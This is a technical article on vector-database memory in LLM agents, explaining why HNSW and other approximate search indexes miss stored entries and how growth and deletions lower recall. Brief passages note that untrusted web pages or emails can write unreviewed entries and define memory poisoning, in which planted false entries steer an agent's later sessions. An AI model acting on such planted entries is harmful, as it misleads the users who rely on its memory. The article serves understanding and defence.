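# Vector-database memory in LLM agents: missed recall, crafted entries and defences

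## How agents keep and look up memories in a vector database

An LLM agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop. The model reads a request, chooses an action such as a web search or a reply, reads the result and continues. On each call the model has only its trained weights and the prompt, which is the text the program gives it, so it carries nothing over from one session to the next. An agent that should use in June what a user mentioned in March therefore needs to store it outside the model. Pasting the whole history into every prompt works only for a while. *Agent Memory* (Omri, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons: histories outgrow any fixed prompt size, the computation needed to read them rises steeply with length, and models often miss facts in the middle of a very long text.

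Many agents store memories in a vector database, which keeps each text alongside a list of numbers representing its meaning and finds the texts whose numbers lie closest to those of a query. A memory entry is one stored piece of text with its numbers and its labels, such as the user, session and date. In the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) calls this kind of lookup the default implementation, often combined with keyword search and filters. Omri and colleagues also list keyword indexes, knowledge graphs and mixtures as options.

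Suppose that in March a user asks an agent to book a flight and adds that she is allergic to nuts. In June she asks the same agent to suggest a dessert to make.

### Writing the entry

The agent first has to decide that the allergy mentioned in March is worth storing. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes how one widely used system does this. A language model receives the latest pair of messages, the ten messages before them and a running summary of the conversation, and extracts facts, in this case perhaps "User is allergic to nuts". For each fact, the system looks up the ten most similar entries in the store. The model then chooses whether to add a new entry, update an old one, delete an old one that the new fact contradicts, or do nothing. Because writing depends on this search, an outdated entry that the search misses stays in the store beside the new one.

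Other systems skip the extraction and store raw stretches of conversation, which requires no model calls and discards nothing. This is often the better choice. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven dedicated memory systems with plain retrieval over the raw history. On LongMemEval-s, a set of questions about long chat histories, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the model, plain retrieval in two rounds got 90% right and the eleven systems got between 63% and 84%. LongMemEval-s suits plain lookup, and on the more demanding MINT-Eval two of the eleven beat plain retrieval with the same model. The paper attributes part of the dedicated systems' shortfall to the writing step, which drops facts, or splits and rewords them so that a search finds them less easily.

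An entry can also be kept but lose an important detail. In an example close to one in *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026), "I am deathly allergic to peanuts" may be shortened to "allergic to peanuts", which leaves out the severity.

In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) measured how often memory systems store the facts they should. They generated long conversations for 20 invented users, marked about 15,000 facts in them, and checked each system's store after each session. Mem0 had extracted 43% of the facts it should have, and MemOS, the best performer, 74%. (Some of the team work at MemTensor, which makes MemOS.) Weighting the facts by importance raises these figures to 65% and 85%. When the team padded each user's history to a million tokens (words or pieces of words), Mem0's unweighted figure fell to 3%, while that of MemOS rose to 82%.

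### Embeddings and similarity

To store a memory, the system passes its text through an embedding model, a neural network that turns text into a fixed-length list of numbers called a vector or embedding. The network is trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that lie close together. The small MiniLM model produces 384 numbers per text, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large produces 3,072.

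Vector search depends less on exact wording than keyword search does. In a test of *Zengram-Lite* (2026), a memory framework that runs in a web browser, the question "what hot beverage do I like?" retrieved the entry "drinks green tea", though the two share no words.

"Close" usually means a high cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(q, x) = (q · x) / (‖q‖ ‖x‖)

The numerator of cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the query vector q and the entry vector x, and the denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For example, with two numbers per vector instead of 3,072, a query (3, 4) and an entry (4, 3) give (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while the same query and an entry (4, −3) give 0. Many systems scale every vector to length one. Squared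 straight-line distance then equals 2 − 2cos, so ranking entries by distance gives the same order as ranking them by cosine.

### Exact and approximate search

In June the agent embeds the dessert request with the same embedding model, fetches the k entries most similar to it, and pastes their texts into the prompt with the request. Experiments commonly set k to 5, 10 or 20. If k is 5 and the allergy entry ranks third, the LLM can leave out the almonds, but if the entry ranks sixth, it won't be in the prompt.

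Exact search compares the query with every stored vector and returns the true k nearest, so search time grows in proportion to the number of vectors. Malkov and Yashunin (2016), in *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search using Hierarchical Navigable Small World*, timed it at 22 milliseconds for 60,000 vectors of 784 numbers and 94 milliseconds for a million vectors of 128 numbers, on what is now old hardware. Exact search is fast for one user with a few thousand entries, but people want a faster method for stores with millions.

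Approximate nearest-neighbour (ANN) search examines only part of the store, so it is faster but may miss true neighbours. The usual measure of its quality is recall@k, the share of the true k nearest vectors that a search returns. If four of the five results are among the true five nearest, recall@5 for that query is 0.8. Published figures average this over many queries.

The most important ANN index here is HNSW (Hierarchical Navigable Small World), which Malkov and Yashunin introduced in the same paper. Widmoser, Kocher and Augsten (2025), in *SHINE*, count it among the primary index structures of many vector databases. HNSW is a layered graph in which each stored vector is a node linked to a limited number of others, mostly near ones. The bottom layer holds every vector. Each layer above holds a random sample of about one in M vectors from the layer below, where M is a setting that also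 caps the links per node. With M = 16 and a million vectors, the next layer up has about 62,500 nodes, then 3,900, then 240, and so on until one or a few remain. Links are short in the bottom layer and long in the sparse upper layers.

A search goes like this:

1. Start at a fixed entry point in the top layer.
2. Look at the nodes that the current node links to, and move to whichever is closest to the query. Repeat until no linked node is closer. This is greedy descent.
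3. Drop to the layer below, starting from the node just reached, and do the same again, down to the layer above the bottom.
4. In the bottom layer, keep a list of the best candidates so far, up to ef_search of them. Keep following the links of the nearest node not yet explored. Stop when that node lies further from the query than the worst one on a full list, and return the best k.

The setting ef_search (called "ef" in the original paper) must be at least k, and it controls how soon the search stops. If ef_search is 3, the list holds nodes at distances 0.21, 0.25 and 0.30, and the nearest unexplored node is at 0.33, the search stops because the list is full and that node is farther away than everything in it. With ef_search at 5, the list would still have room, so the search would follow the links of the node at 0.33 and might find an entry at 0.18 that the shorter search missed. A larger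 ef_search makes the search slower but reduces the number of missed entries.

This can greatly reduce the work of a search, since the upper layers bring it near the right region in a few steps. Malkov and Yashunin argue that the work grows only with the logarithm of the store's size. But their argument assumes an idealised graph, and their supporting simulations used vectors of very few numbers. They left open whether the result holds for long vectors such as text embeddings. Widmoser and colleagues counted over 6,000 nodes visited per query on their largest dataset.

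IVF (inverted file) is simpler. It sorts the vectors into clusters, compares the query with the centre of each cluster, and searches only the few clusters whose centres are nearest. It misses any true neighbour in a cluster it skipped. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *SwiftMem* that agent memory frameworks can use either kind of index, and that no single index is best on every dataset and measure.

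### How agent memory differs from a document collection

The textbook use of vector search is a fixed collection of documents that is indexed once and queried by many people. Agent memory, as Omri and colleagues describe it, is changeable state that the agent's own interactions produce. There is often one store per user, and the system may append to it, summarise it, link it or rewrite it from session to session. Yuan, Zhang and Nazarian (2026), in *AgentIR*, give the example of a support agent that holds about five million records by its 800th turn, keeps adding more, and makes 5 to 20 lookups at each step. At the old timing of 94 milliseconds per search, twenty exact searches over even one million vectors would take almost two seconds.

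Most lookups also use a filter. *AgentIR* labels each record with its role, session, agent, tool and time, and applies session and role filters before scoring any records. *Zengram-Lite* limits every lookup to a scope, such as one user or one project. The filter changes which results are correct. For the dessert request, the true top k are the k nearest entries among this user's own.

Besides the user's own words, Omri and colleagues list tool calls, documents, execution traces and feedback from the environment among a memory system's inputs. A web page or an email that the agent reads can therefore leave an entry in memory, usually without anyone reviewing it. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) adds that incoming information may be uncertain, partial or contradictory, whereas an ordinary database simply overwrites the old value. Du describes a feedback loop in which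 the agent's decisions determine what it writes to memory and those entries shape its later decisions, so one bad entry can do damage for many steps.

Finally, a memory store often holds a fact only once. In an example from *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026), a user names a favourite cosmetics brand in session 4 and never mentions it again, while later sessions fill up with the brands that a neighbour, a roommate and a colleague like. An encyclopedia would repeat an important fact on several pages, so a search that missed one page would likely find another. If a search had an independent 90% chance of finding each of three such pages, it would find at least one 99.9% of the time, compared with 90% for a single entry.

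### Three places to lose a fact

For the allergy to reach the model in June, the system must have written it in March, its embedding must rank among the k nearest to the dessert request, and the index must return it. The chances multiply:

P(fact reaches the model) = P(written) × P(in the exact top k, given written) × P(index returns it, given in the exact top k)

In an invented example, an agent stores a fact with probability 0.8, a stored entry ranks high enough to be retrieved with probability 0.7, and the index finds such an entry with probability 0.95. Of 1,000 users who each mention an allergy once and later ask for a recipe, 200 have no entry in the store, 240 have an entry that ranks too low, and 28 have an entry that ranks high enough but that the index misses. The agent retrieves the allergy for the other 532. A perfect index would raise the success rate from 53% to 56%, while increasing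 the ranking probability to 0.9 would raise it to 68%.

The index still matters. When a user asks outright "what am I allergic to?", the middle factor is close to 1, and the index accounts for a larger share of the remaining failures. If an agent needs ten separate facts for a task and the index has a 0.95 chance of returning each one, it would return all ten only about 60% of the time if misses were independent.

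The formula's last factor resembles recall@k, but recall@k is an average over queries and entries, and the index can find a particular entry much more or less often than that. The product is also slightly too low, because when the index misses an entry nearer to the query, the entry ranked k + 1 can take its place in the results.

The 28 are index misses, entries that exact search would return but the ANN index does not, typically because the search stopped before reaching them. The 240 are embedding misses, entries that even exact search ranks too low because their embeddings are not close to the query's. Running the same query again with exact search shows which kind a miss is. A larger ef_search can fix an index miss but not an embedding miss.

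Embedding search can miss relevant memories very often. In *Keep It InMind*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) planted facts such as a tree-nut allergy in the middle of a long chat history, then made requests that the facts should affect, such as asking for a macaron recipe (macarons contain almond flour). Six memory systems answered direct questions about the facts correctly 76% to 100% of the time, but on the indirect requests, the planted fact got into the prompt in only 0.8% to 12% of cases. When the fact was placed in its prompt, the model handled 84% of the requests properly, so it could usually make the connection. Replacing MiniLM with an embedding eight times as long helped a little but left most of the gap. Connecting the allergy to the recipe takes knowledge about baking that neither text contains, and the search has to choose its entries before the model sees any of them. Li and colleagues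 deliberately chose hard cases, discarding 700 of their 1,000 candidate pairs because the request resembled the fact too closely, so the 12% is not an estimate for everyday requests.

There is less evidence on how misses divide between the index and the embedding. In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) tested nine combinations of writing and search methods on 1,540 questions. Depending on the combination, 11% to 46% of the questions failed because the prompt lacked the needed information, and only 4% to 8% because the model misused relevant information it had. But the larger category includes both entries the search missed and entries that never held enough detail. Garg and colleagues separate writing from lookup by checking, for each fact, whether the store has it, whether the critical details survived, whether the search returned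 it and whether the model used it. Neither study separates index misses from embedding misses.

None of the three factors measures whether the entry is true. If the entry from March wrongly reads "User's sister is allergic to nuts", the lookup in June can work perfectly and the almonds will still go into the dessert. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (Orogat and Mansour, 2026) describes a store that holds a project deadline of March 15 and, in a later entry, the new deadline of April 20. A query about the deadline may return the old date, even if the index has perfect recall. Chen and colleagues show an error made when the entry is written. A user says that a new fascination with parrots has made them reconsider an earlier dislike, and the system stores "Dislikes parrots". Across the systems they tested, at most 62% of the extracted entries counted as accurate. These false entries come from ordinary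 use. Others come from memory poisoning, in which someone gets false or harmful entries into an agent's memory so that they affect later sessions.

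## How an approximate search misses an item that is stored

### A graph of five entries

An index miss can happen in a store of five entries. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, so entries are points on a plane, and the query is at (0, 0). The agent needs entry T, which is also the nearest to the query. The table shows the bottom layer of an HNSW graph. The search descends through the upper layers and enters this one at E.

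| Node | Position | Distance to query | Links to |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | (5, 2) | 5.39 | A, C |
| A | (2.5, −1) | 2.69 | E, B |
| B | (2, −1) | 2.24 | A |
| C | (0, 3) | 3.00 | E, T |
| T | (0, 1) | 1.00 | C |

Under the rules that Malkov and Yashunin give, a search with ef_search set to 2 goes like this:

1. The list of best candidates holds only E.
2. The search follows E's links and finds A and C. Both are nearer than E, so they push it off the list, which now holds A (2.69) and C (3.00).
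3. A is the nearest node not yet explored. Its link leads to B (2.24), which pushes C off the list.
4. B is next, and it has no new links.
5. The nearest unexplored node is now C, at 3.00. The list is full and its worst member is A, at 2.69. C is further away than that, so the search stops and returns B.

T was one link beyond C, and the search never computed its distance. With ef_search at 1, the list holds E, then A, then B, and the search again returns B.

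With ef_search at 3, C stays on the list with A and B. C is the furthest of the three when the search gets to it, but the search stops only if the next node is strictly further away than the furthest one on the list. It therefore explores C, finds T at distance 1.00 and returns it.

The only route to T runs through C, which is further from the query than A and B are. A search with a short list abandons such detours. *Dynamically Detect and Fix Hardness for Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025) defines *Escape Hardness* as an upper bound on the list size that greedy search needs to get from a given start to a given target. For this query, the search needs a list of 3 to get from E to T. According to the same paper, graphs tend to be poorly connected around hard queries.

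A link between B and T would have fixed the problem, and an HNSW builder with room for two links per node would add it in a store this small. In a large store it might not. The builder picks links for a new entry by running the same kind of approximate search, which can overlook a near neighbour. A node that goes over its cap on links also drops some of them. (Growth, deletions and filters can do further damage.)

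The result also depends on chance. With a different random draw for the upper layers, the descent might have ended at C instead of E, and then even ef_search 1 would have found T. Insertion order also matters. Malkov and Yashunin describe its effect as slight, but *The Impacts of Data, Ordering, and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Recall* (Elliott and Clark, 2024) reports that recall shifted by up to 12 percentage points with insertion order and with local intrinsic dimensionality, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which nearby entries differ.

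### Why one query finds the entry and another doesn't

If the query moves up slightly, to (0, 0.3), C is 2.70 away and A is 2.82 away, so the search goes from E to C instead of A, and then to T. It finds T even with ef_search at 1, although the graph is the same as before. A reworded question has a slightly different embedding, so an agent can find a memory with one phrasing and miss it with another. Asking again in the same words doesn't help, because the search takes the same path through an unchanged graph.

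In the five-entry graph, a search from E with ef_search at 1 finds any entry whose exact embedding is the query. A developer who tested the store by searching for each entry's own text would therefore conclude that everything works.

The agent also can't tell from the returned list whether T is missing from the store or only from the results. With k and ef_search both at 2, the search for (0, 0) returns B at 2.24 and A at 2.69. The list has the right number of results, in the right order, with correct distances. If someone had deleted T, exact search would return the same entries and distances.

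Loh and Lee (2026) point out in *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases* that re-ranking an HNSW result with exact distances removes false neighbours but can't reveal missed ones, because the search never visited them. To guarantee recall, a search has to bound what the unvisited vectors could contain, and a graph walk doesn't do that.

*DARTH* (2025) describes a small model that estimates, partway through an HNSW search, what share of the true neighbours the search has found. The model uses features of the search process, and the system stops the search early once the estimate reaches a target. But the estimate is statistical, and the list of results does not include the features the model needs.

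### How bad it can get

In the five-entry graph, raising ef_search from 2 to 3 was enough to find the missed entry. Indyk and Xu (2023), in *Worst-case Performance of Popular Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Implementations*, built data for which the candidate list has to hold about a tenth of the store.

Indyk and Xu's data also lie on a plane. For a million points, they placed 800,000 in one dense square block and 100,000 in each of two smaller blocks, P and P′. The query's nearest neighbour is in an isolated group of five points. It is about 4,100 units from the query, while the nearest corner of P is 6,000 away and the nearest corner of P′ about 10,800. The index's graph links the nearest neighbour to points in P′ but not to points in P. Every point in P is closer to the query than any point in P′, so the search goes through all 100,000 points of P before it tries P′. P corresponds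 to A and B in the five-entry graph, and P′ to C. For HNSW, Indyk and Xu also added thin chains of points, 0.44% of the total, to keep the blocks connected.

The tests used the original authors' code on stores of 100,000 to 2 million points. With a candidate list as long as 10% of the store, HNSW returned on average 10% of the true five nearest points. Nine other graph indexes returned between 0% and 42%. For a million points, a list that long holds 100,000 candidates, far more than an ordinary ef_search of a few hundred.

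The construction differs from real embeddings in having two numbers per vector instead of hundreds, very regular blocks with huge gaps between them, and one query placed where it does the most harm. Indyk and Xu stress that their results don't contradict the good benchmark scores of these indexes, and they leave open whether carefully chosen queries could cause the same failure on real data. An agent's store might contain something similar, such as thousands of near-identical tool logs near a lone fact, but Indyk and Xu didn't test such data.

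One index in Indyk and Xu's study, Microsoft's graph index DiskANN, did have a guarantee. It prunes links with a parameter α, usually 2. In its "slow preprocessing" version, the builder considers every other point when it picks a point's links. They prove that greedy search on this graph returns a point at most about (α + 1)/(α − 1) times as far from the query as the true nearest, or 3 times at α = 2. The search is fast if the data have a low intrinsic dimension, and on the hard data it found the exact answer in two steps. HNSW's linking rule corresponds to α = 1, where the denominator is zero and the bound sets no limit. But the slow version of DiskANN took several hundred hours to build for stores above 100,000 points, and a point three times as far away as the nearest could easily be an irrelevant memory.

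Even in a well-linked graph, a search that stops according to list length can miss the nearest item. A graph is navigable if greedy search can get from any node to any other when the query is exactly the target's embedding. In *Distance Adaptive Beam Search for Provably Accurate Graph-Based Nearest Neighbor Search*, Al-Jazzazi, Diwan and colleagues (2025) prove that on some navigable graphs with n nodes, the standard search can fail with a list as long as n − 3, and the item it returns can be farther from the query than the true nearest by any factor. They also prove that a rule that stops according to distance does have an accuracy guarantee on navigable graphs, but they have no worst-case bound on its running time.

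*On Worst-Case Guarantees for Graph-Based Vector Search* (Daliri, Daneshvaramoli and colleagues, October 2026) proves a much more general result. Any method that runs greedy search over a graph of the stored vectors needs time proportional to the size of the store on some data, whatever its links, starting node or stopping rule. This holds even if there is unlimited time to build the graph and the answer only has to be within some fixed factor of the nearest vector's distance.

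The proof uses vectors at right angles, each longer than the last. Take four vectors of lengths 1, 2, 3 and 4 along four separate axes. The squared distance between two of them is the sum of their squared lengths. If the query is the vector of length 4, the others lie at √17, √20 and √25, so the order is 1, 2, 3. If the query is the vector of length 3, the others lie at √10, √13 and √25, so the order is 1, 2, 4. Whatever the query, the other vectors rank from shortest to longest. A greedy search chooses where to go by comparing nodes' distances to the query, so these comparisons give the same results for every query until the search reaches the target. It therefore visits the nodes in one fixed order, and for most targets it must visit at least a quarter of them. The argument extends to HNSW and to cosine similarity.

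This construction needs as many numbers per vector as there are vectors. With 3,072 numbers per embedding, at most 3,072 entries can be at right angles to one another, so the construction doesn't apply to a store of a million entries. Exact search is fast on a store of 3,072 entries or fewer.

Daliri and colleagues have a weaker result for random vectors with far fewer dimensions, proportional to the logarithm of the number stored, n. If a search keeps only the single best node and must find every stored vector from that vector's own embedding, the starting node needs roughly √n links. That is on the order of 1,000 for a million entries, ignoring constants, while HNSW indexes usually cap links at a few dozen. HNSW keeps a longer list of nodes in its bottom layer, and whether the bound extends to such searches is an open question.

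The same authors get around their lower bound by adding Steiner points, extra nodes that the search can pass through but never returns. The construction imitates an older method, locality-sensitive hashing, by drawing random lines through the space and cutting each into segments. Vectors that are close together tend to fall into the same segment, so a Steiner point for each segment can lead the search to the entries in it. Finding an entry at most c times as far away as the nearest one takes about n^(1/(c−1)) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. For c = 3 and a million entries that is about 1,000 steps, but the graph needs around n^1.5 extra nodes, or a billion. At c = 2 the bound is about n steps, no better than reading the whole store.

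The paper also tests a practical version that needs little computation. It groups the data into clusters and adds the cluster centres to a DiskANN graph as extra nodes, called Steiner points. On GloVe-200, a set of word vectors, adding extra nodes equal to 5% of the store gave the same recall@1 with about 25% fewer distance computations, but there was no gain at recall@100. Results on other datasets were often better, though not always, and the paper presents the method as a starting point for further work.

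### What an average recall hides

These constructions show that bad queries can exist for any graph index, but they don't show how common such queries are on ordinary data. Average recall doesn't show this either. For example, an index that misses one of the ten nearest entries on every query has an average recall@10 of 0.9, and so does an index that returns all ten on 90% of queries and none of them on the other 10%.

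Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robustness*, found that real indexes with the same average recall can differ in how often they miss every true neighbour. They tuned DiskANN and ScaNN to an average recall@10 of 0.9 on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million text passages with real search questions. DiskANN returned all ten true neighbours for 76.6% of queries and none for 4.8%. ScaNN, a Google index that divides the vectors into clusters as IVF does, returned none for fewer than 1%. HNSW fell between the two on this dataset, with fewer perfect results and fewer total failures than DiskANN.

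They propose a measure called Robustness-δ@K, the share of queries whose recall@K is at least δ:

Robustness-δ@K = (number of queries with recall@K ≥ δ) / (number of queries)

In Robustness-δ@10, the user sets δ to the lowest recall the application can tolerate. In the invented example, Robustness-0.2@10 is 1.0 for index X and 0.9 for index Y. On MS MARCO, Robustness-0.1@10 was 0.991 for ScaNN and 0.952 for DiskANN. Two standard ranking measures, MAP and NDCG, didn't help distinguish the indexes because they correlated almost perfectly with average recall (r² above 0.98 on all four datasets).

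At the same average recall, graph indexes had 3.4 to 7.6 times as many queries with recall below 0.1 as cluster-based indexes, depending on the dataset. Graph indexes also had more queries with recall of 0.9 or above, so neither family is best for every purpose.

How much the tail matters depends on what the agent needs. If any one of the ten entries would do, index X never fails and index Y fails on 10% of queries. If the agent needs one particular entry, equally likely to be any of the ten, both indexes miss it 10% of the time, which is the failure rate that average recall implies. This second case is common because an agent's memory often holds a fact only once. Even then, the tail affects which queries fail, since index Y's misses fall on the same queries every time.

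Graph indexes also returned worse results when they failed. Wang and colleagues tested text searches over ten million images. On queries where HNSW had a recall@10 of 0.3 or less, more than 41% of the vectors it returned were outside the true top 100. For IVF, the figure on queries with equally low recall was under 2%. When they traced some of HNSW's failed queries, with ef_search as high as 4,096, they found that the search had entered the wrong region of the graph and stopped at a local optimum, as the search for T did at B. At typical ef_search values, fetching 100 results instead of 10 still failed to recover the closest true neighbours in over half of the severe failures.

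Higher average recall helps, but some queries still miss stored items. In a test from *Distribution-Aware Exploration for Adaptive HNSW Search* (2025), HNSW reached an average recall of 0.97 on MS MARCO with ef_search set to twice k, but about 1,000 queries were still below 0.9. Loh and Lee tuned three kinds of index to an average recall of 0.99 at k = 100, and 5% to 19% of queries still fell below 0.99, a strict threshold that a query fails by missing two of its 100 neighbours.

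Loh and Lee's other result is more worrying for agents. They tuned the indexes using stored vectors as queries, then tested them with real user questions or text searches for images. Between 51% and 99.6% of these queries had recall below 0.99. An agent's queries are requests and its entries are mostly statements, so a developer who tunes an index on the entries alone creates the same mismatch between tuning queries and real ones.

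### Which queries do badly

Mahdizadeh Shahri, Prammer and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Reducing Search Quality Differences in Vector Similarity Search*, asked whether low recall affects queries at random. They indexed word vectors from Twitter with HNSW in pgvector, a widely used vector extension for PostgreSQL, then clustered the stored vectors and assigned each query to the nearest cluster. Average recall was 0.87, above their target of 0.85, but queries assigned to one cluster averaged 0.21, while those assigned to another of similar size averaged 0.99. Over 90% of the words in the low-recall group were Arabic, and over 92% of those in the high-recall group were in Latin script.

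They then varied the set-up in several ways, each time comparing a low group with a high one. The groups may differ from row to row.

| Set-up | Low group's recall | High group's recall |
|---|---|---|
| HNSW, 100 numbers per word | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| HNSW, 200 numbers per word | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| IVF, 100 numbers per word | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| HNSW, ef_search 20 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| HNSW, ef_search 160 | 0.70 | 0.97 |

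Raising ef_search eightfold more than doubled the low group's recall but left it well short of the high group's recall at the lower setting. It also wasted computation on queries that already had good recall. The paper's own system, RCheck, sets the search effort separately for each group, and at the same throughput it brought 8% to 47% more queries up to the target.

The embeddings here represent single words and come from GloVe, an old family of models, so the Arabic result may not carry over to the sentence embeddings that agents use. If a similar effect occurs there, an agent that serves people in many languages could have excellent average recall and still regularly fail to retrieve the memories of one group of users.

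### Predicting recall from the embeddings

Herman (2026), in *Closed Forms and Synthetic Twins*, tried to use statistics of the embeddings, without labelled data, to predict an index's recall before building it. The formulas worked for some methods that compress vectors, but not for HNSW. At first, the measured HNSW recall fell inside the predicted range for 11 of 22 combinations of embedding model and dataset. After Herman revised the formulas, it did so for 14 of 34. The formulas still predicted fairly well which embedding models would do better than others on the same texts.

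Simulation worked better. Herman grouped the real embeddings into 64 clusters and recorded each cluster's size, centre and spread. He then generated artificial vectors with the same statistics (a "synthetic twin"), built an HNSW index on them and measured its recall. Over 17 embedding models and about 25,000 documents, the twin's recall differed from the real index's by 0.039 on average. The twin's recall was usually too high, because real data are slightly harder to search than tidy clusters. When Herman replaced the artificial queries with real ones, the error fell to 0.011.

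Building an index on small samples of the real documents and extrapolating to the full size is a cruder method, but it did just as well, with an error of 0.012. So someone who already has the documents gains little from the twin, at least for HNSW.

At a million documents, a full-size twin failed. It now underestimated recall, with an error of 0.124 for artificial queries and 0.204 for real ones. Herman attributes this to fine local structure in a million real documents, which helps a graph search and which 64 smooth clusters erase. Building several smaller twins and extrapolating reduced the error to about 0.06. Measuring the real recall of one embedding model, and correcting the forecasts for the others by the same amount, reduced it to about 0.027. These forecasts are of average recall, so they don't show which queries would fall into the tail.

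Herman also found that HNSW recall is directly affected by the score margin, the gap in similarity between the k nearest entries and those ranked below them. Training one extra layer on top of an embedding model nearly tripled this margin and left the set of nearest neighbours almost unchanged. With ef_search at 16, HNSW's recall rose from 0.922 to 0.994. However, the extra layer also changed the order within that set. On 300 questions with human relevance labels, the share of relevant passages that exact search placed in its top 10 fell from 0.992 to 0.930. For an agent that fetches only five or ten entries, the extra layer would mean fewer index misses and more embedding misses.

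## How growth, deletions and filters lower recall

Unlike the fixed stores in the examples so far, an agent's store gains entries with every session and loses others when facts change, and almost every lookup covers only one user's entries. Under these conditions, an index that worked well on the first day can miss more and more entries over time.

### Growth

If a developer tunes ef_search on 100,000 entries and never changes it, recall can fall as the store grows. Maghrebi, Eslami and Dayan (2026) tested this in *A Power Law in Logarithm's Clothing*. They drew increasingly large random samples from several datasets, built an HNSW index on each with the same settings, and compared its ten results per query with those of exact search. Recall dropped considerably as the samples grew, even though the index did slightly more work per query. In a larger store, more entries lie close to any query,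 but the candidate list stays the same size.

The usual remedy is to measure recall against exact search from time to time and raise ef_search when it has slipped. Maghrebi and colleagues measured what this costs. At each size they chose the smallest ef_search that reached a recall target between 90% and 99%, then counted the distances the search computed. If Malkov and Yashunin's logarithmic argument held for these data, making the store ten times larger would add only a fixed amount of work. Instead the work grew as a power of the store's size N:

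distance computations ∝ N^c, with c between 0 and 1

This happened on all eight datasets, including text embeddings with 768 and 1,536 numbers per vector, and for both HNSW and Vamana, the graph inside DiskANN. The exponent depends on the data, the recall target and the build settings:

c = c₀ + α ln(1 / (1 − recall)) − γ₁ ln(ef_construction) − γ₂ ln(M)

Here ef_construction is the length of the candidate list the builder uses to find a new entry's neighbours. For HNSW on embeddings of Wikipedia text, the fitted values are c₀ = 0.310, α = 0.079, γ₁ = 0.037 and γ₂ = 0.022. With M = 32 and ef_construction = 200, c is about 0.27 at 95% recall and 0.40 at 99%. Growing from one million to ten million entries therefore multiplies the work by about 1.9 at 95% recall and 2.5 at 99%. Under logarithmic growth the work would rise by 17%, and with exact search it would rise tenfold. The index is still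 well worth having, but someone has to keep raising ef_search as entries are added.

In every test, at least 80% of the work came after the search had reached the query's neighbourhood, while it looked for the remaining true neighbours. To find them, it has to examine entries slightly further away than the k-th nearest. About k(1 + ε)^d entries lie within (1 + ε) times the k-th neighbour's distance, where d is the local intrinsic dimensionality. For k = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 67 entries when d is 20 and 174 when d is 30. In most of the datasets, d rose linearly with log N, because a larger sample reveals directions of variation that a smaller one misses. The number of entries to examine is exponential in d, so it grows as a power of N, which explains the N^c growth.

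Once the data densely fill every neighbourhood, d should stop rising and the computation needed should grow more slowly. The text dataset SpaceV showed this slowdown as it grew to a billion vectors. Two image datasets followed the power law from 100,000 vectors to a billion.

These problems hardly matter for an agent that keeps a separate store for each user. Omri and colleagues project that a million tokens of one user's history would take about 7 megabytes in a plain embedding store, which exact search can scan quickly. Growth matters when many users share one index (the same projection gives 0.7 terabytes for 100,000 users), or when an agent logs everything it does, like the support agent in *AgentIR*.

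### Deletions and updates

When a memory's text changes, its embedding changes too, so an update amounts to a deletion and an insertion. HNSW handles insertions routinely, but deletions are harder because each node stores its outgoing links and not its incoming ones. Removing a node cleanly means searching for the nodes that link to it and giving each of them new links.

Most vector databases delay removing a deleted node by using soft deletion. They mark the node with a tombstone, keep walking through it during searches, and leave it out of the results. According to *Ghost Vectors* (2026), a search spends as much computation on a deleted node as on a live one. Deleted nodes also still affect which path a search takes, so an entry that one user deleted can influence another user's results in a shared graph. Someone with access to the raw storage can also reconstruct the deleted embedding.

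Tombstones are good for recall, at a price. *Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks* (2025) compares several deletion methods for HNSW on text and image vectors:

- Tombstones gave the best recall, better even than rebuilding the index after every batch. By the end of the run, they needed about three times as many distance computations as the paper's own local repair method, SPatch.
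- SPatch ended 2 to 5 percentage points of recall below rebuilding and 5 to 10 below tombstones.
- Removing nodes without any repair was fast but lost recall most quickly.

*MERIT* (2026) describes a less favourable case, in which recall keeps falling because leftover links bring deleted nodes onto the candidate list, where they take places from live entries. The two results are compatible if implementations differ in whether deleted nodes count towards ef_search. If they do count, an ef_search of 100 leaves only about 50 places for live entries when half the nodes around the query are deleted.

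Agent memory may be prone to losing recall through deletions, because successive versions of a fact have similar embeddings. An agent that rewrites "current status of the project" every week for a year leaves about fifty deleted nodes clustered around the live one.

#### Entries that no link leads to

Tombstones also waste space, so the popular library hnswlib can reuse a deleted entry's slot for a new entry. *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates* (Xiao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can make other entries unreachable.

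The five-entry graph from the previous section shows how a deletion can leave an entry with no incoming links. Only C links to T. Suppose the user deletes C, and the system reuses its slot for an unrelated memory. The repair step picks new links for C's neighbours, E and T, from a pool of those neighbours, their own neighbours and the new entry. E links to A, its nearest candidate. It does not link to T, because HNSW skips a candidate that is closer to an already chosen neighbour than to the node itself, and T is 3.2 from A but 5.1 from E. T links to A, but no entry links to T.

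No ef_search value can fix this index miss. Even searching for T's own text fails, which makes the fault easier to catch than the misses in the previous section. A developer can search for every entry by its own embedding and see which ones never come back.

Xiao and colleagues repeatedly deleted a random 5% of the points in SIFT, a standard set of image descriptors, and inserted them again. After about 3,000 rounds, between 3% and 4% of the points were unreachable and recall had fallen by about 3%. Raising ef_search did not restore the lost recall.

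The test replaced the whole dataset 150 times. An agent that rewrote each memory once a month would need more than twelve years to match that, but one that replaced 5% of a scratchpad every five minutes would do so in about ten days. The test also never deleted points that were already unreachable, so these accumulated, whereas in ordinary use some would eventually be deleted. However, each round put back the same vectors, which is a milder change than in a store whose topics drift.

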